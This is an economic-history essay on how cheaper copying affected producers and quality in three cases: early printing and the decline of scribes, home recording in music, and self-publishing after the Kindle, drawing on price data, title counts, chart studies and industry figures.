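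Part of that drop occurred because printers sold books with different contents, formats and decoration from those of the scribes. When Dittmar and Seabold adjusted for this, the annual fall shrank to 1.7 percent, which is still about 82 percent over a century. The adjusted figure better measures the change in the cost of a given book. In a separate series that AI Impacts reports for the Netherlands, real book prices fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, or 1.8 percent a year.

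The cost of copying itself fell much faster than that. The Venetian humanist Benedetto Brugnoli, whom Lee quotes, estimated that twenty men could print more in a month than a hundred could copy in a year, which makes each printer at least sixty times as productive as a scribe. AI Impacts cites a modern estimate that the labour cost of a copy fell by a factor of about 340. Buyers got only a fraction of this saving, because the price also had to cover paper, type and transport, and many towns had only one printer.

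Dittmar and Seabold found that when one more printing firm set up in a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent. The general decline in prices took twelve years to match that fall, or seventeen after adjusting for content and format. Prices fell even more when a town went from one printer to several. Books were so expensive to transport that a printer in the next city put little pressure on a local monopolist. How much readers gained from cheaper copying therefore depended partly on how many firms took up the press. Printers who could no longer compete on price tried to offer something different, which gave them a reason to look for new texts.

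The printing press may not explain all of the fall in English book prices. The economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 prices from before 1450, and they vary widely with the size and finish of the manuscript. They seem to fall sharply around 1350, which one economist attributes to the arrival of paper as a substitute for parchment. AI Impacts concludes that printing looks like a break in the trend if the series starts after paper arrived, but might be one more step in a long decline if it starts earlier.

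Lower prices did not immediately put books into most people's hands. In Leu's figures, 500 folio sheets cost about four guilders until 1480 and two guilders by the Reformation, when a journeyman in a manual trade earned roughly one guilder a month. A printed Bible cost six guilders. The five-volume Aristotle published in Venice in the 1490s cost as much as a good saddle horse. Leu thinks a broader public could afford single sheets and the occasional book only from the 1520s. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Dittmar and Seabold's data, the price of 200 pages eventually fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's.

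### What the critics said

In 1473 or 1474 Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar on the Venetian island of Murano, wrote to the doge, Venice's head of state, asking him to ban printing. According to Lee, he argued that scarcity had once forced people to prepare texts with care, whereas printers in a hurry to beat their rivals filled books with errors. He also complained that cheap grammars let people who barely spoke proper Italian set up as Latin teachers, that printers chased new customers with the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus, and that crude translations of the Bible encouraged the ignorant to interpret it for themselves.

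He had an interest in opposing printing, since his convent prized making manuscripts and he copied them himself. He accused the printers, many of them German, of coming to Italy to put scribes out of work. But people with less to lose made some of the same complaints. In 1470 the humanist Niccolò Perotti wrote that the books then in circulation were so inaccurate that they would have been better left unprinted. In 1481 Gerolamo Squarciafico published a gloomier view in the voice of a dead scholar, Francesco Filelfo, who laments that printers are illiterate.

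At least one case supports them. In 1471 a Bologna press issued the first printed edition of Ovid's works, which was full of mistakes. A far better edition appeared in Rome a few months later. Readers treasured the Bologna edition because it was first, and the Rome edition became obscure. In this case a bad edition drove out a good one, which is a stronger claim than that average quality fell.

One Ovid doesn't show how often this happened, though, and the critics rarely compare printers with scribes on equal terms. Copyists made plenty of mistakes too. *Industrial Conditions of the Past*, a chapter by the American printer Daniel Berkeley Updike on the website C82, describes the manuscript copyists of Paris as often extremely inaccurate, which is why the university there licensed and supervised them. But a compositor's mistake spoiled a whole edition, while a scribe's spoiled only one copy.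 Printing also let one careful editor improve hundreds of copies at once, which is how the Venetian printer-scholar Aldus Manutius made his name. It may have widened the gap between good and bad texts without changing the average quality much.

In the early sixteenth century, Erasmus complained that printers filled the world with books that were "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libelous, mad, impious and subversive", and that in such a flood even useful works lost their value. The historian Ann Blair quotes him in a passage excerpted in Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500*. Useful works could lose value through this congestion even if every good book were still published. Erasmus did not oppose printing. He was one of the century's bestselling authors, and a Basel printer issued his collection of proverbs in 1513. But he and other humanists wanted people to read the ancients, and the new books competed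 with ancient works.

Praise for printing also came from people with a stake in it. The friar Iacopo Filippo Foresti, whom Lee counts among the enthusiasts, published a popular history of the world in 1483 for readers who could never have afforded a manuscript.

Surviving books make fifteenth-century printing look better than it was, whereas Filippo's account makes it look worse. Collectors kept handsome folios, and more than 500 copies of the Nuremberg Chronicle, a lavishly illustrated history, still exist. According to Bibliopolis, the books most at risk of being lost were schoolbooks, cookery books, almanacs, practical manuals and cheap works in everyday languages. The authorities burned others during the Reformation. A lost almanac wasn't necessarily a poor one, since people may have worn it out because it was useful. The claim that printing diluted quality is plausible for the accuracy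 of classical texts in the 1470s. Beyond that, the evidence can't confirm it or rule it out.

### Scribes before and after 1470

Dated manuscripts are better evidence about the scribes' trade than any that survives about quality. The book historian Paul Needham, quoted in History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*, counted about 10,400 dated manuscripts from the fifteenth century. There were 688 from 1446–50, when Gutenberg was developing his press, and 1,035 from 1466–70. The count was highest for the two decades from 1451 to 1470, almost two-thirds above the previous two.

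The number of dated manuscripts then fell sharply while printing grew rapidly. Needham found 800 from 1471–75, 531 from 1476–80 and 309 from 1486–90. Presses had issued perhaps 350 surviving editions by the end of 1469, and they issued more than 400 in the next two years and nearly 800 in the two after that. Leu describes much the same pattern in the German Empire, where printed books overtook manuscripts in 1469 and manuscript output had fallen by 1490 to less than 30 percent of its 1460s level. Most libraries stopped buying manuscripts after 1468, although Carthusian libraries continued until about 1476.

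In 1468, almost twenty years after the invention of printing, scribes were doing better than ever. Cheaper paper, a movement to reform the monasteries and other changes had raised demand for books, and for a while there was enough work for both scribes and presses. Printing began to hurt scribes once enough towns had presses to supply the most popular texts. Someone who studied only the first fifteen years would have concluded that scribes had withstood the new technology.

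The counts don't measure jobs, however. A growing share of fifteenth-century manuscripts were what Needham calls self-written, made by the writer for his own use. About 250 handwritten copies survive of a Latin–German dictionary called *Vocabularius Ex quo*, and students wrote many of the copies that name their writer. When such a student bought a printed dictionary instead of copying one, one fewer manuscript was made, but nobody lost any income.

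### Did the scribes fight back?

Updike says that the copyists of France fought the press fiercely and were strong enough to keep it out of Paris for a full twenty years. He quotes the French historian Mellottée, who wrote that 6,000 men lived by transcribing manuscripts in 1470 and that a few years later they had almost disappeared.

Other writers found very little resistance, including another American printer, De Vinne, in his 1876 history *The Invention of Printing*. Neddermeyer titled an article *Why were there no riots of the scribes?* The French historian Henri Bouchot, in a text on the e-book site Litres, dismisses as a fable the popular story that the Paris scribes denounced printing as the devil's work, because the registers of the Paris high court contain no such proceedings. He concedes that the city's booksellers had their own organization and every reason to want printed books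 suppressed.

Updike's case is weakest on timing. Venice, a rich trading city with close links to Germany, got its first press only in 1469, and Paris got one at about the same time. The technique spread with the people who knew it, mostly German craftsmen looking for a town to work in, which can explain a gap of twenty years without any blockade by scribes. Heynlin and Fichet, who brought the first press to Paris, were also scholars of the Sorbonne, a college of the university that licensed the copyists. In 1474 the king applied the scribes' old regulations to the printers, which looks more like a transfer of the trade from one group to the other than a defeat of the scribes. Elsewhere scribes had few means of keeping anyone out because, as Dittmar and Seabold point out, printing fell outside the rules of the guilds, the associations that controlled entry to most urban trades.

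Updike's chapter also gives a milder account, in which there was "no abrupt transition". Many copyists carried on until they died and were not replaced, while others became writing-masters or accountants. Needham's counts allow a rough test of this. If every copyist had worked for 30 or 40 years and none had been replaced, output would have fallen by a quarter to a third in a decade. Dated manuscripts fell by half between the late 1460s and the late 1470s. Retirement alone therefore can't explain the fall, and either many professionals gave up early or the amateurs stopped first. The second explanation would help to explain the lack of protest, since students who no longer had to copy out dictionaries had no reason to object.

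Some manuscript workers found work in printing. Early printed books came off the press unfinished, and illuminators painted the first page and filled in coloured initials and paragraph marks by hand. This work later shrank as ornament began to be printed too. Leu reports that woodcut borders and title frames spread rapidly after 1486, and that by the late 1490s more than a third of works printed in Germany had printed ornament of this kind. The Florentine bookseller Vespasiano da Bisticci and the collector Federico da Montefeltro continued to prefer manuscripts, as luxuries. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, but returned to copying when his press collapsed.

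We can learn little from printing about the other two kinds of incumbent. Without copyright, no firm could live off owning texts, and most of the authors on sale were dead. The closest equivalent to working creators was scholars, who did well. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker, though a few stars pulled the average 70 to 90 percent higher. Professors' salaries rose sharply once presses spread through Italy in the 1470s, most of all in sciences such as anatomy and astronomy. Dittmar and Seabold think that print changed how people assessed ideas and made reputations, so universities had to compete for talent. Cheap books advertised the teaching and prestige that these professors sold, and did not replace them.

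### Printers who failed

Printers struggled too. Gutenberg lost a lawsuit to Johann Fust, who had financed him. Lee explains that presses were fairly cheap, but type, paper and labour were not, and a printer had to pay for a whole edition before he sold a copy. If he misjudged demand, he went out of business, as many Venetian printers did in the crisis of 1472–73. Successful books were vulnerable to piracy, since a rival could get hold of the proofs and rush out his own version. Of the roughly one hundred printing houses that worked in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were still active in the following decade, and ten survived the century.

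Small jobs kept many of the other printers in business. Pettegree estimates that a big book took about eighteen months to print and another eighteen to recover its costs, whereas a printer could produce a pamphlet in two days and make a profit within the week. An order for indulgences was better still, because one customer took the entire run and usually paid cash. Even the most ambitious publishers wanted this work, and authors learned to make sure that printers did not set their books aside for it. Income from these small jobs, whose products have mostly been lost, thus paid for much of the serious print that libraries kept.

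The firms that grew large did so by controlling sales. Anton Koberger of Nuremberg started printing soon after 1470 and by 1489 owned the biggest printing business in Germany. He opened branch offices from Lyon to Cracow. In the last years of his life, from 1505 until 1513, he did no printing and worked only as a publisher and bookseller.

The printers' own workmen eventually staged the organized revolt that people look for among the scribes. In 1539 journeymen in Lyon stopped work over poor food, lower wages and the masters' habit of replacing them with cheap apprentices, and armed bands of strikers patrolled the streets. In Paris the masters drew up regulations that set the working day from five in the morning until eight at night. Journeymen there went on strike in August 1539, when the king made the regulations law, and the dispute lasted until a compromise in 1572 that satisfied neither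 side.

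## Home recording: evidence from charts, critics' lists and interviews

Recorded music is much better documented than early printing, but it is harder to isolate the effect of any one change. Cheap recording software, cheap distribution and free copying by listeners all arrived within a few years of each other. Early printers could copy books cheaply but still had to cart them to market, so historians can study cheap copying on its own.

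### Recording and distribution

The multitrack cassette machines of the 1980s had few tracks and noisy tape, so most people used them for demos. Pro Tools, which Digidesign released in 1991, moved recording onto a computer's hard disk, where an engineer could cut, copy and shift a performance much as a writer edits text. At first the equipment was too expensive for most homes, but prices fell during the 1990s, and from 2004 Apple's GarageBand offered similar but simpler tools on ordinary computers.

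According to Pager and Priest, recording even a song for voice and guitar about thirty years ago required renting a studio at several hundred dollars an hour. The engineers they interviewed largely agreed that a beginner can now make a serviceable vocal recording with an adequate microphone and an inexpensive device to connect it to a laptop.

GarageBand came out one year after the iTunes Store. If songs became more numerous or better after 2000, the cause could be cheaper recording, cheaper distribution or both.

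The cassette era offers limited evidence on whether recording or distribution was the greater barrier for musicians. For two decades from 1979, musicians could record cheaply at home, but selling a record still required a pressing plant, a warehouse and shops. At the end of that period, the major labels still had roughly 90 percent of sales. Waldfogel reports that in the following decade, when anyone could sell online, independent labels' share of top-selling albums rose from about 12 to 35 percent. This suggests that distribution was the greater barrier, but the comparison is not decisive because a four-track cassette machine was also a much poorer tool than a computer in 2005.

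### How many more releases

The MusicBrainz database, which volunteers maintain, lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007. Waldfogel describes this rise, about 11 percent a year, as steady. Other sources show a tripling between 2000 and 2010, or about 12 percent a year. On these figures, growth in the 2000s looks much like growth in the 1990s, so it would not count as an output flood.

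However, the database may hide a break, since volunteers could easily have missed more of the older records or the newer ones. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, used data on albums from 1980 to 2010 and found a sharp increase after 2000, which came from independent labels and digital-only albums. In earlier decades, some of those albums might have been cassettes that a band sold at its gigs and no database recorded.

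The evidence for a flood of new music is much stronger in the streaming years. Pager and Priest cite a figure of 120,000 new tracks uploaded a day by about 2023, or about 44 million a year, which is 125 times the MusicBrainz count for 2007. The two numbers measure different things, and many uploads are probably alternative versions or old recordings under new titles. But even if nine-tenths of them were, the rest would imply growth of about 17 percent a year since 2007. So the clearest surge came well after recording software had become cheap, and mostly before AI-made music arrived in quantity.

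### Waldfogel's index of music quality

After Napster, American record companies warned that piracy would leave them unable to invest in new artists. Waldfogel (2011), in *Music Piracy and its Effects on Demand, Supply, and Welfare*, explains why a drop in investment would matter to listeners too. Most people tire of the music they own, so they would lose a good deal if new songs stopped appearing, even if every old song remained available. He therefore tried to measure whether the songs released each year were getting better or worse.

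Waldfogel did this in two ways. One uses critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums of all time. Each list shows how many of its albums came out each year, but lists differ in length and in the years they cover, and one from 1998 can't include anything from 2003. He therefore used a regression to combine a few dozen lists. Here, this statistical method separates the effect of the list from the effect of the release year. The result is one number for each year from 1960 to 2008, which is high when critics who made different lists often chose albums from that year.

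The other approach uses what people play and buy. Songs lose their appeal with age, which is the main reason radio stations in 2008 played more songs from 2007 than from 1987, so the comparison has to be between songs of the same age. If two-year-old songs got 8 percent of airplay in 2004 and 10 percent in 2008, then the songs from 2006 did better at that age than the songs from 2002 had, which suggests that people liked them more. Waldfogel applied this method to American airplay and, separately, to gold and platinum awards, which are given for sales of half a million copies and for each million.

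| Measure | Evidence | Release years before Napster | Release years after 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' lists | A few dozen "best of" lists | Rises to 1970, then falls, with a smaller peak in the mid-1990s | Flat |
| Airplay | US radio, 2004–08 | Rises to 1970, then falls | Rises sharply |
| Sales | Gold and platinum awards, 1970 to the early 2000s | Rises to 1970, then falls | Rises sharply |

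By all three measures, the best new music did not get worse when the industry's revenue collapsed, but the measures give different results on whether it improved. The critics' measure had been falling just before Napster and was flat afterwards. Waldfogel interprets this as a relative improvement, which assumes the fall would otherwise have continued.

In slides for a talk in Paris, Waldfogel (2017) lists the limits of the critics' measure. It records the opinions of an elite, covers only the very best albums, and doesn't measure what people listen to. Airplay and sales address the last limit but have other problems. If radio stations simply moved towards newer songs between 2004 and 2008, the airplay measure would show music improving even if it hadn't. The sales awards data end in the early 2000s, so they include few years after Napster. But they cover several decades of buyers, so one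 generation's taste is less likely to have decided the result.

The correction for age is also rough, because it applies an average rate of ageing to albums that age very differently. In a survey that Waldfogel cites, the value that people put on a Beatles album they owned rose by 26 percent a year, while the value they put on a Britney Spears album fell by 28 percent a year.

These measures track something close to kth-best quality. They can't test quality dilution, because no critic or radio station sampled the average song. The nearest thing to evidence about the bottom of the market is play counts from streaming services. Of the 184 million tracks on these services in 2023, 158 million had fewer than 1,000 plays that year, including 46 million with none, though some of those may be good songs that nobody found.

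Even if the best music did improve, cheaper production may not be the reason. Waldfogel bases his case for the link on the growing share of bestsellers released by independent labels. He assumes that the major labels had rejected these records, or would have, so the records might not exist if costs had stayed high. His and Aguiar's estimate of the gain to listeners depends on the same assumption. But independent labels may have released more records because recording became cheaper, because distribution did, or for both reasons.

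### Who made the hits

Pager and Priest tested recording on its own. They took 766 different tracks from the Billboard Hot 100, the Rolling Stone Top 100 and the Spotify Top 200 in selected weeks between March 2020 and September 2023, and looked up everyone with a production credit on each. They counted a track as plausibly home-made if the artists had no professional experience and did everything themselves, or if their only outside helper had no clear professional record.

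Eight tracks, or 1 percent, qualified. Counting every borderline case, including artists who had worked as producers for other people, raised the number to 20, or 2.6 percent. The average track in the full sample credited 5.5 recording professionals besides the artist. The Weeknd's "Blinding Lights" credited ten.

Of the 122 tracks that reached a top 20, only Oliver Anthony's "Rich Men North of Richmond" was plausibly home-made. His manager recorded it outdoors with one microphone, which an amateur with a tape recorder could have done decades earlier, so it is weak evidence for the effect of software. ElyOtto's "SugarCrash!" is better evidence. He reportedly recorded and mixed the 80-second song in GarageBand, and it spread on TikTok. Two of the eight were new versions of songs that had already been hits.

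The 1 percent figure counts only hits made without an outside professional at any stage. A singer who recorded a whole song in her bedroom and then paid $150 for mastering, the final polish before release, would count as professionally assisted. The other 99 percent may therefore include songs recorded at home.

Pager and Priest also estimate that, outside the big labels, an artist is four to ten times more likely to chart with a professional recording than with a home-made one. They compare the 52 professionally recorded tracks that charted without a major or large independent label with the five to eleven home-made tracks in their full sample. But the likelihood of charting also depends on how many tracks of each kind were made. Home-made tracks probably far outnumber professional ones, so the real gap is likely to be much wider. Part of it has nothing to do with sound, though, because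 musicians who expect an audience have more reason to pay for help.

### What a good recording costs

Pager and Priest interviewed nine producers and engineers and three record label executives in depth to find out why so few home recordings succeed. Most thought about 5 percent of home recordists could take a song from start to finish at a competitive standard, though estimates ranged from under 1 percent to 20 percent. One engineer said that three-quarters of the home recordings he receives need rescuing rather than fine-tuning.

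The interviewees said a ten-song album typically costs $40,000 to $50,000. An artist who records at home without a producer and pays only for mixing (balancing and blending the separate tracks) and mastering needs at least $8,500 to $10,000. Pager and Priest conclude that professional recording costs 10 to 40 percent less than it did before 2000.

Producers and engineers have an interest in saying that nobody can manage without them. Pager and Priest concede this, but point out that the three label executives have the opposite interest, since they pay for that work, and that two of them work for independent labels with tight budgets. Labels still pay for professional help, and so do musicians who have tried doing without it.

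Their explanation is that most of the expense was always skilled labour. Software made equipment cheap, but someone still has to decide where the microphones go, which of thirty takes to use and how to keep the guitar from drowning out the voice. The rock musician David Lowery said he needed three days to mix one song, while a professional would mix two a day and do it better. He calculated that if his band valued its extra time at the minimum wage, recording at home cost more than hiring a studio.

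Cheap tools also created new work. Now that engineers can correct every note and drumbeat, listeners expect them to. Because musicians can record as many takes as they like, they send in more, and somebody has to sort through them all. Some of the saving from cheaper equipment therefore went into a more polished product.

### Which cost really fell

This conflicts less than it seems to with Waldfogel's view that cheaper production helped cause a golden age, because Waldfogel classifies records by who released them, while Pager and Priest classify them by who made them. The 52 professionally recorded tracks that charted without a big label support both Waldfogel's argument, because no major label was involved, and Pager and Priest's, because skilled professionals made them. Only the handful of home-made hits would support the stronger claim that amateurs with laptops can replace both major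 labels and skilled professionals.

The two accounts also concern recordings of different quality. Waldfogel writes that an artist can now make a "passable" recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, which none of the interviewees would dispute. The cost of a passable recording has collapsed to the price of the equipment, which Pager and Priest put at two to three thousand dollars for someone who wants to do every stage. After that, another song takes time but no more money. The cost of a recording that can compete on the charts has fallen modestly, while the cost of putting either kind on sale around the world has fallen to almost nothing.

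Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that a song needed to earn only $19 in its first year to be worth releasing, but a competitive recording costs at least $850 a song. Most of the extra releases must therefore have been made for less than that, or by people who didn't expect their money back. The additional hits were mostly professional recordings that reached the public without a major label's approval.

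So the extra records and the extra hits may have had different causes. Nobody has measured the effects of cheap software and cheap distribution separately, but software probably explains much of the growth in the number of tracks. Distribution probably explains more of the growth in independent successes, because small labels could already find $20,000 to make an album but could not get it into thousands of shops.

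### Studios

In *The Software Slump?* (2009), the geographer Leyshon describes how software first helped the studios of the leading recording cities and later hurt them. From the late 1970s, it encouraged specialist firms to take over separate parts of recording, and the cities where those firms clustered gained a larger share of labels' recording budgets. From the mid-1990s, cheaper digital equipment let musicians do what had previously required a studio. Studios closed, and many engineers lost their jobs or had too little work. The London closures listed by the music site Echoes and Dust include Olympic in 2009, Garden in 2012 and Britannia Row in 2015.

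Studios had other troubles at the time besides the software that Leyshon blames. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could home recording doom professional music studios?* reported losses in London, Los Angeles, New York and Nashville, and cited both home recording and shrinking label budgets as causes. Those budgets shrank partly because piracy had cut the labels' income. Property prices mattered as well. The trade magazine Mix pointed out that the land under a city studio can be worth far more than the business, and gave New York's Hit Factory as an example. An owner who closed a studio and sold the property in a rising market may have made money by doing so.

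Writers have also tended to concentrate on iconic studios rather than the wider sector, as Kirby (2015) notes in *The Evolution and Decline of the Traditional Recording Studio*, a history of British studios since the 1930s. The wider sector looks healthier. DCMS's *Music Studio Market Assessment* (2021), a study for the British government's culture department, mapped 1,858 open recording, production and rehearsal studios in England and 624 that had closed, probably within the previous fifteen years. The study recorded closures only when researchers came across them and did not count openings, so its figures can't show whether the total rose or fell.

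According to the Greater London Authority's count in *Music recording studios*, London had 111 recording studios in 2018 and 116 in 2022. Over those four years, 18 closed, one left London and 24 opened. The closure rate was 16 percent, against 10 percent for the performing arts generally, but the opening rate was 21 percent, against 6 percent. By then, at least, the crisis Leyshon described had given way to rapid turnover.

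The surviving commercial studios have been under financial pressure. Owners told the DCMS researchers that their rates had stagnated or fallen over twenty years, because anyone can now open a small studio and undercut them. Rent and local property taxes made up about a third of their costs, and owners saw property as the main reason for closures. In a small survey, 57 percent of people who used a home studio also used a commercial one, so home recording has replaced some studio work and brought in customers for the rest. Studios have also passed some of the risk to employees. In 2006 Air Studios, one of London's largest, made its staff engineers freelance. The Strad's *The plight of UK recording studios* (2026) reports that English studios are now asking for relief from property taxes as their running costs surge.

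### Labels

Record labels suffered a worse financial collapse than this comparison suggests. Waldfogel reports that inflation-adjusted sales of physical recordings in the United States fell from $12.8 billion in 1999 to $5.5 billion in 2008. Digital sales made up part of the loss, but total revenue still fell by a third. Piracy explains much of this decline. Cheap recording explains very little of it, and by itself did much less harm to labels than to studios.

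Home recording pushed down studio rates, which saved labels money at the studios' expense. A label can also wait until a home-made song becomes popular and then sign the artist, so the recording serves as a free audition. In Pager and Priest's sample, four of the artists whose home-made tracks reached the top 200 signed with major labels this way.

Labels also sell promotion, which stayed expensive and became more valuable as the number of tracks grew. They also own old recordings, which newcomers can't replicate. Pager and Priest report that three-quarters of plays on streaming services go to music more than eighteen months old, and more than half to music more than five years old. Studios have little such protection, because they are usually paid for their time and own nothing that keeps earning after the session.

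How much the major labels lost to independents depends on what one counts. About 96 percent of new releases in 2023 came from independent labels or from artists who released their own work. Yet a major or large independent label backed more than nine in ten of the tracks that Pager and Priest found on the charts between 2020 and 2023. This does not necessarily contradict the 35 percent that Waldfogel found for independents in 2010, since he groups large independents with the other independents and counts albums rather than songs. Pager and Priest also report that independent artists' share of streaming revenue is growing.

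### Musicians

There is less evidence on musicians themselves. Waldfogel found that sales became less concentrated on the top albums as the number of releases grew. The top 1 percent of artists get more than 90 percent of streams, which seems to point the other way, but that figure partly reflects which artists are counted. If nine million people with no listeners joined a million working artists, the top 1 percent would grow from 10,000 artists to 100,000, and its share of streams would rise even though listeners had not changed their habits.

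The evidence is clearer that most musicians can't make a living from recordings alone. Pager and Priest calculate that an artist needs three to five million Spotify plays to earn $15,000, and in 2023 only one track in 2,000 reached a million. They accept that plenty of mid-level musicians still earn a decent living. Neither their study nor Waldfogel's follows the same musicians from before 2000 onwards, so it remains unclear whether those established before then lost income to newcomers, to piracy or to their own old records.

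## Self-publishing: evidence from bestseller lists and title counts

Books show the effect of cheaper distribution more clearly than music, where recording and distribution became cheap at almost the same time. Novelists had used word processors for years before the Kindle launched in 2007, and the Kindle made it cheaper to reach readers but not to write.

### The Kindle store

Kindle Direct Publishing let authors sell a book without getting it approved, paying for a print run in advance, or finding space for it in a shop. Amazon's CreateSpace service also let them offer a paper edition, which it printed to order with no setup fee.

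Mark Coker founded the rival service Smashwords in 2008. In Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing's Output and Influence Continue to Grow*, he says that most firms that authors used to pay to print their books were "vanity presses", which made their money by selling authors overpriced services and did nothing to solve the problem of distribution.

Waldfogel notes that creative labour is the main input into a book. Self-publishing required more of it from authors, who now had to arrange their own editing, covers and publicity. Cheap distribution could still raise output, because a manuscript that no publisher wanted previously had almost no chance of earning anything. Many rejected manuscripts also already existed, so the first years of the boom probably include books written long before.

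### Counting the titles

The usual counts come from Bowker, the company that issues ISBNs in the United States. An ISBN is a number that identifies one edition of a book. In the table, the figures up to 2012 come from Bowker's *Self-Publishing in the United States, 2008-2013* (2014), the 2015 figure from Jane Friedman's *Self-Publishing Activity Continues to Grow, With a Fascinating Shift*, and the last two from Publishers Weekly's *Number of Self-Published Titles Jumped 40% in 2018* (2019) and *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026).

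| Year | Self-published ISBNs | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 85,468 | – |
| 2010 | 152,871 | 34% |
| 2012 | 393,421 | 60% |
| 2015 | 727,125 | 23% |
| 2018 | 1.68 million | 32% |
| 2022 | 2.46 million | 10% |

The count of self-published ISBNs rose 29-fold in fourteen years, and by 2022 there were more than four for each of the 584,283 from traditional publishers. The earlier trend is harder to establish, but the growth rates that Bowker announced in 2012 imply about 75,000 self-published titles in 2007 and growth of only about 13 percent the following year. One year is a weak baseline, but growth was several times faster for the next decade, so this looks like an output flood. Fiction made up about one in seven of the 2.3 million self-published titles in 2021, according to Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing Is Thriving, According to Bowker Report*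 (2023).

Bowker's figures leave out most of the books that the Kindle made possible. Amazon requires an ISBN for paperbacks and hardcovers but not for e-books, which it tracks with its own identifier. In 2018, 1.4 million of the 1.68 million self-published titles were print editions from CreateSpace. Bowker's count of self-published e-books fell slightly in 2013, perhaps only because more authors were publishing directly through Amazon.

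The figures are too high in other ways. A book counts twice if its paperback and e-book have separate ISBNs, and a large order from one self-publishing platform produced a spike in 2019. Bowker's Beat Barblan told Publishers Weekly (2014) that the counts "indicate trends rather than absolutes".

Friedman thinks nobody will know the full total unless Amazon releases its own figures. Reimers and Waldfogel instead searched Amazon's catalogue month by month. From 2020 to mid-2022 they found a steady total of about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month, including those from traditional publishers. Bowker's total for self-published books fell by 15 percent between 2020 and 2021 and only partly recovered in 2022. The number of new titles had therefore roughly levelled off before ChatGPT, and the later surge on Amazon was a new increase.

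Copyright registrations miss nearly all of this increase. Registration is optional in the United States. The Authors Guild's *Writers Legal Guide* (2022) explains that publishers usually agree by contract to register an author's book, whereas self-published authors have to do it themselves. Registrations of books and similar texts were between 129,000 and 189,000 a year from 2020 to 2024, less than a tenth of the number of self-published ISBNs.

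### Self-published bestsellers

In *Storming the Gatekeepers* (2015), Waldfogel and Reimers traced who had first published each book on *USA Today*'s weekly list of the 150 top sellers across all genres and formats. The list included no self-published books when the Kindle appeared. By 2012, according to Waldfogel's 2022 study, over a tenth of the books on it were originally self-published, as were over 40 percent of the romance titles. Waldfogel gives 2014 as the date for the romance figure in his 2017 survey, but the rise was fast either way.

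The self-published share of bestsellers depends on whether one counts listings or titles. The weekly charts in Waldfogel (2015), *Digitization and the Quality and Quantity of New Music, Books, and Movies*, a set of slides, are based on listings, so a novel that stays on the list for twenty weeks counts twenty times. A tenth of the listings means 15 of the 150 places in an average week.

If publishers would have turned these books down, readers of bestsellers gained from them, because each one outsold a book that would otherwise have had its place. The gain was probably smaller than their tenth of the list suggests, for two reasons. First, the list ranks books by copies sold, so a novel at 99 cents can outsell a better one at $12.99. Second, some of these writers did not need self-publishing to reach readers. Coker says that the romance writers who were first to self-publish successfully already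 had publishing careers, and began by reissuing their old novels as cheap e-books once they had regained the rights. Tracing each book's first publisher excludes those reissues, but not the new books that the same writers then published themselves.

The list also can't show whether quality rose or fell overall, because it always has 150 places. If every book published in 2013 had been worse than its equivalent in 2006, the list would still have been full each week. The *USA Today* data are evidence of who wrote the most popular books, but they are evidence of kth-best quality only if we assume that established authors kept writing as well as before.

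The bestseller list provides almost no evidence about quality dilution because it includes so few self-published books. It featured 20,264 different titles over 24 years, or about 840 a year. If a tenth of those began as self-published books, about 85 made the list each year, compared with 393,421 self-published ISBNs in 2012. That is roughly one self-published book in 4,600.

Reviews cover too few self-published books to fill the gap. Newspapers and magazines publish about 50,000 book reviews a year, many of the same books. In 2014, 700,000 titles of every kind and age had Goodreads reviews, while self-publishers had registered 1.4 million ISBNs in the previous six years. Even if half of those ISBNs were for duplicate editions, most of the self-published books probably had no Goodreads review.

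Average quality very likely fell. Book sales are partly predictable, so the manuscripts that agents and editors rejected should have been worse on average than those they accepted, at least by the standard of what sells. But nobody compared a random sample of self-published books from these years with a sample from publishers.

### The large publishers

American e-book sales in general-interest publishing grew from $69 million in 2008 to $1.5 billion in 2012, according to *The Publishing Ecosystem in the Digital Era*, the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of John B. Thompson's *Book Wars*. E-books then levelled off at a little under a quarter of sales. Print sales held up, so publishers kept most of their business in a format where shops, warehouses and print runs still mattered.

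American book publishers' revenue didn't change as we would expect if self-publishing had been the main threat to them. In the Economic Census figures that Waldfogel reports, their receipts, adjusted for inflation, fell from $38.1 billion in 2002 to $32.6 billion in 2007, before the Kindle could have had any effect. Over the next five years, which included a deep recession, receipts fell to $28.7 billion. They then rose slightly to $29.1 billion between 2012 and 2017, while the number of self-published ISBNs tripled.

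E-books were the exception. By 2022 self-published authors had 51 percent of the copies sold and more than 34 percent of the revenue, according to Bookstats, which collects online sales data from Amazon, Apple and Barnes & Noble. Those shares imply that a self-published e-book sold for about half as much as a publisher's. The self-published revenue, $874 million, was less than 8 percent of the $11.5 billion that Americans spent on books in 2019.

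Publishers had decided not to match these prices. In 2010 five of the six largest took over setting e-book prices from Amazon, and many new bestsellers went from $9.99 to $12.99 or $14.99. On a $12.99 e-book, the retailer kept 30 percent and the publisher typically passed a quarter of the rest to the author, who received about $2.27. Amazon paid self-published authors 70 percent of the price on e-books priced between $2.99 and $9.99, so an author who charged $2.99, less than a quarter as much, still received about $2.09.

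Publishers could still offer an advance, editing and a place in bookshops, and they had little competition for the most sought-after books. In 2022 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. Bertelsmann*, blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster. The case concerned books expected to sell well enough to justify an advance of at least $250,000. The five largest publishers controlled 91 percent of this market, Legal Dive reports. That share partly reflects how the market was defined, because the U.S. Department of Justice argued that it "properly excludes self-publishing". The share is good evidence that the big firms remained dominant over other publishers, but it doesn't measure how many authors stopped offering them books.

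The vanity presses did worse. Author Solutions, the largest group, sold printing and publishing packages to authors, so it was a craft supplier in the same sense as a recording studio. Its output of ISBNs nearly doubled from 2008 to a peak of 52,548 in 2011, as enthusiasm for self-publishing brought in customers. Penguin's owner, Pearson, bought the company for $116 million in 2012. By 2015 its output had fallen to 23,930 ISBNs, while CreateSpace's had reached 423,718.

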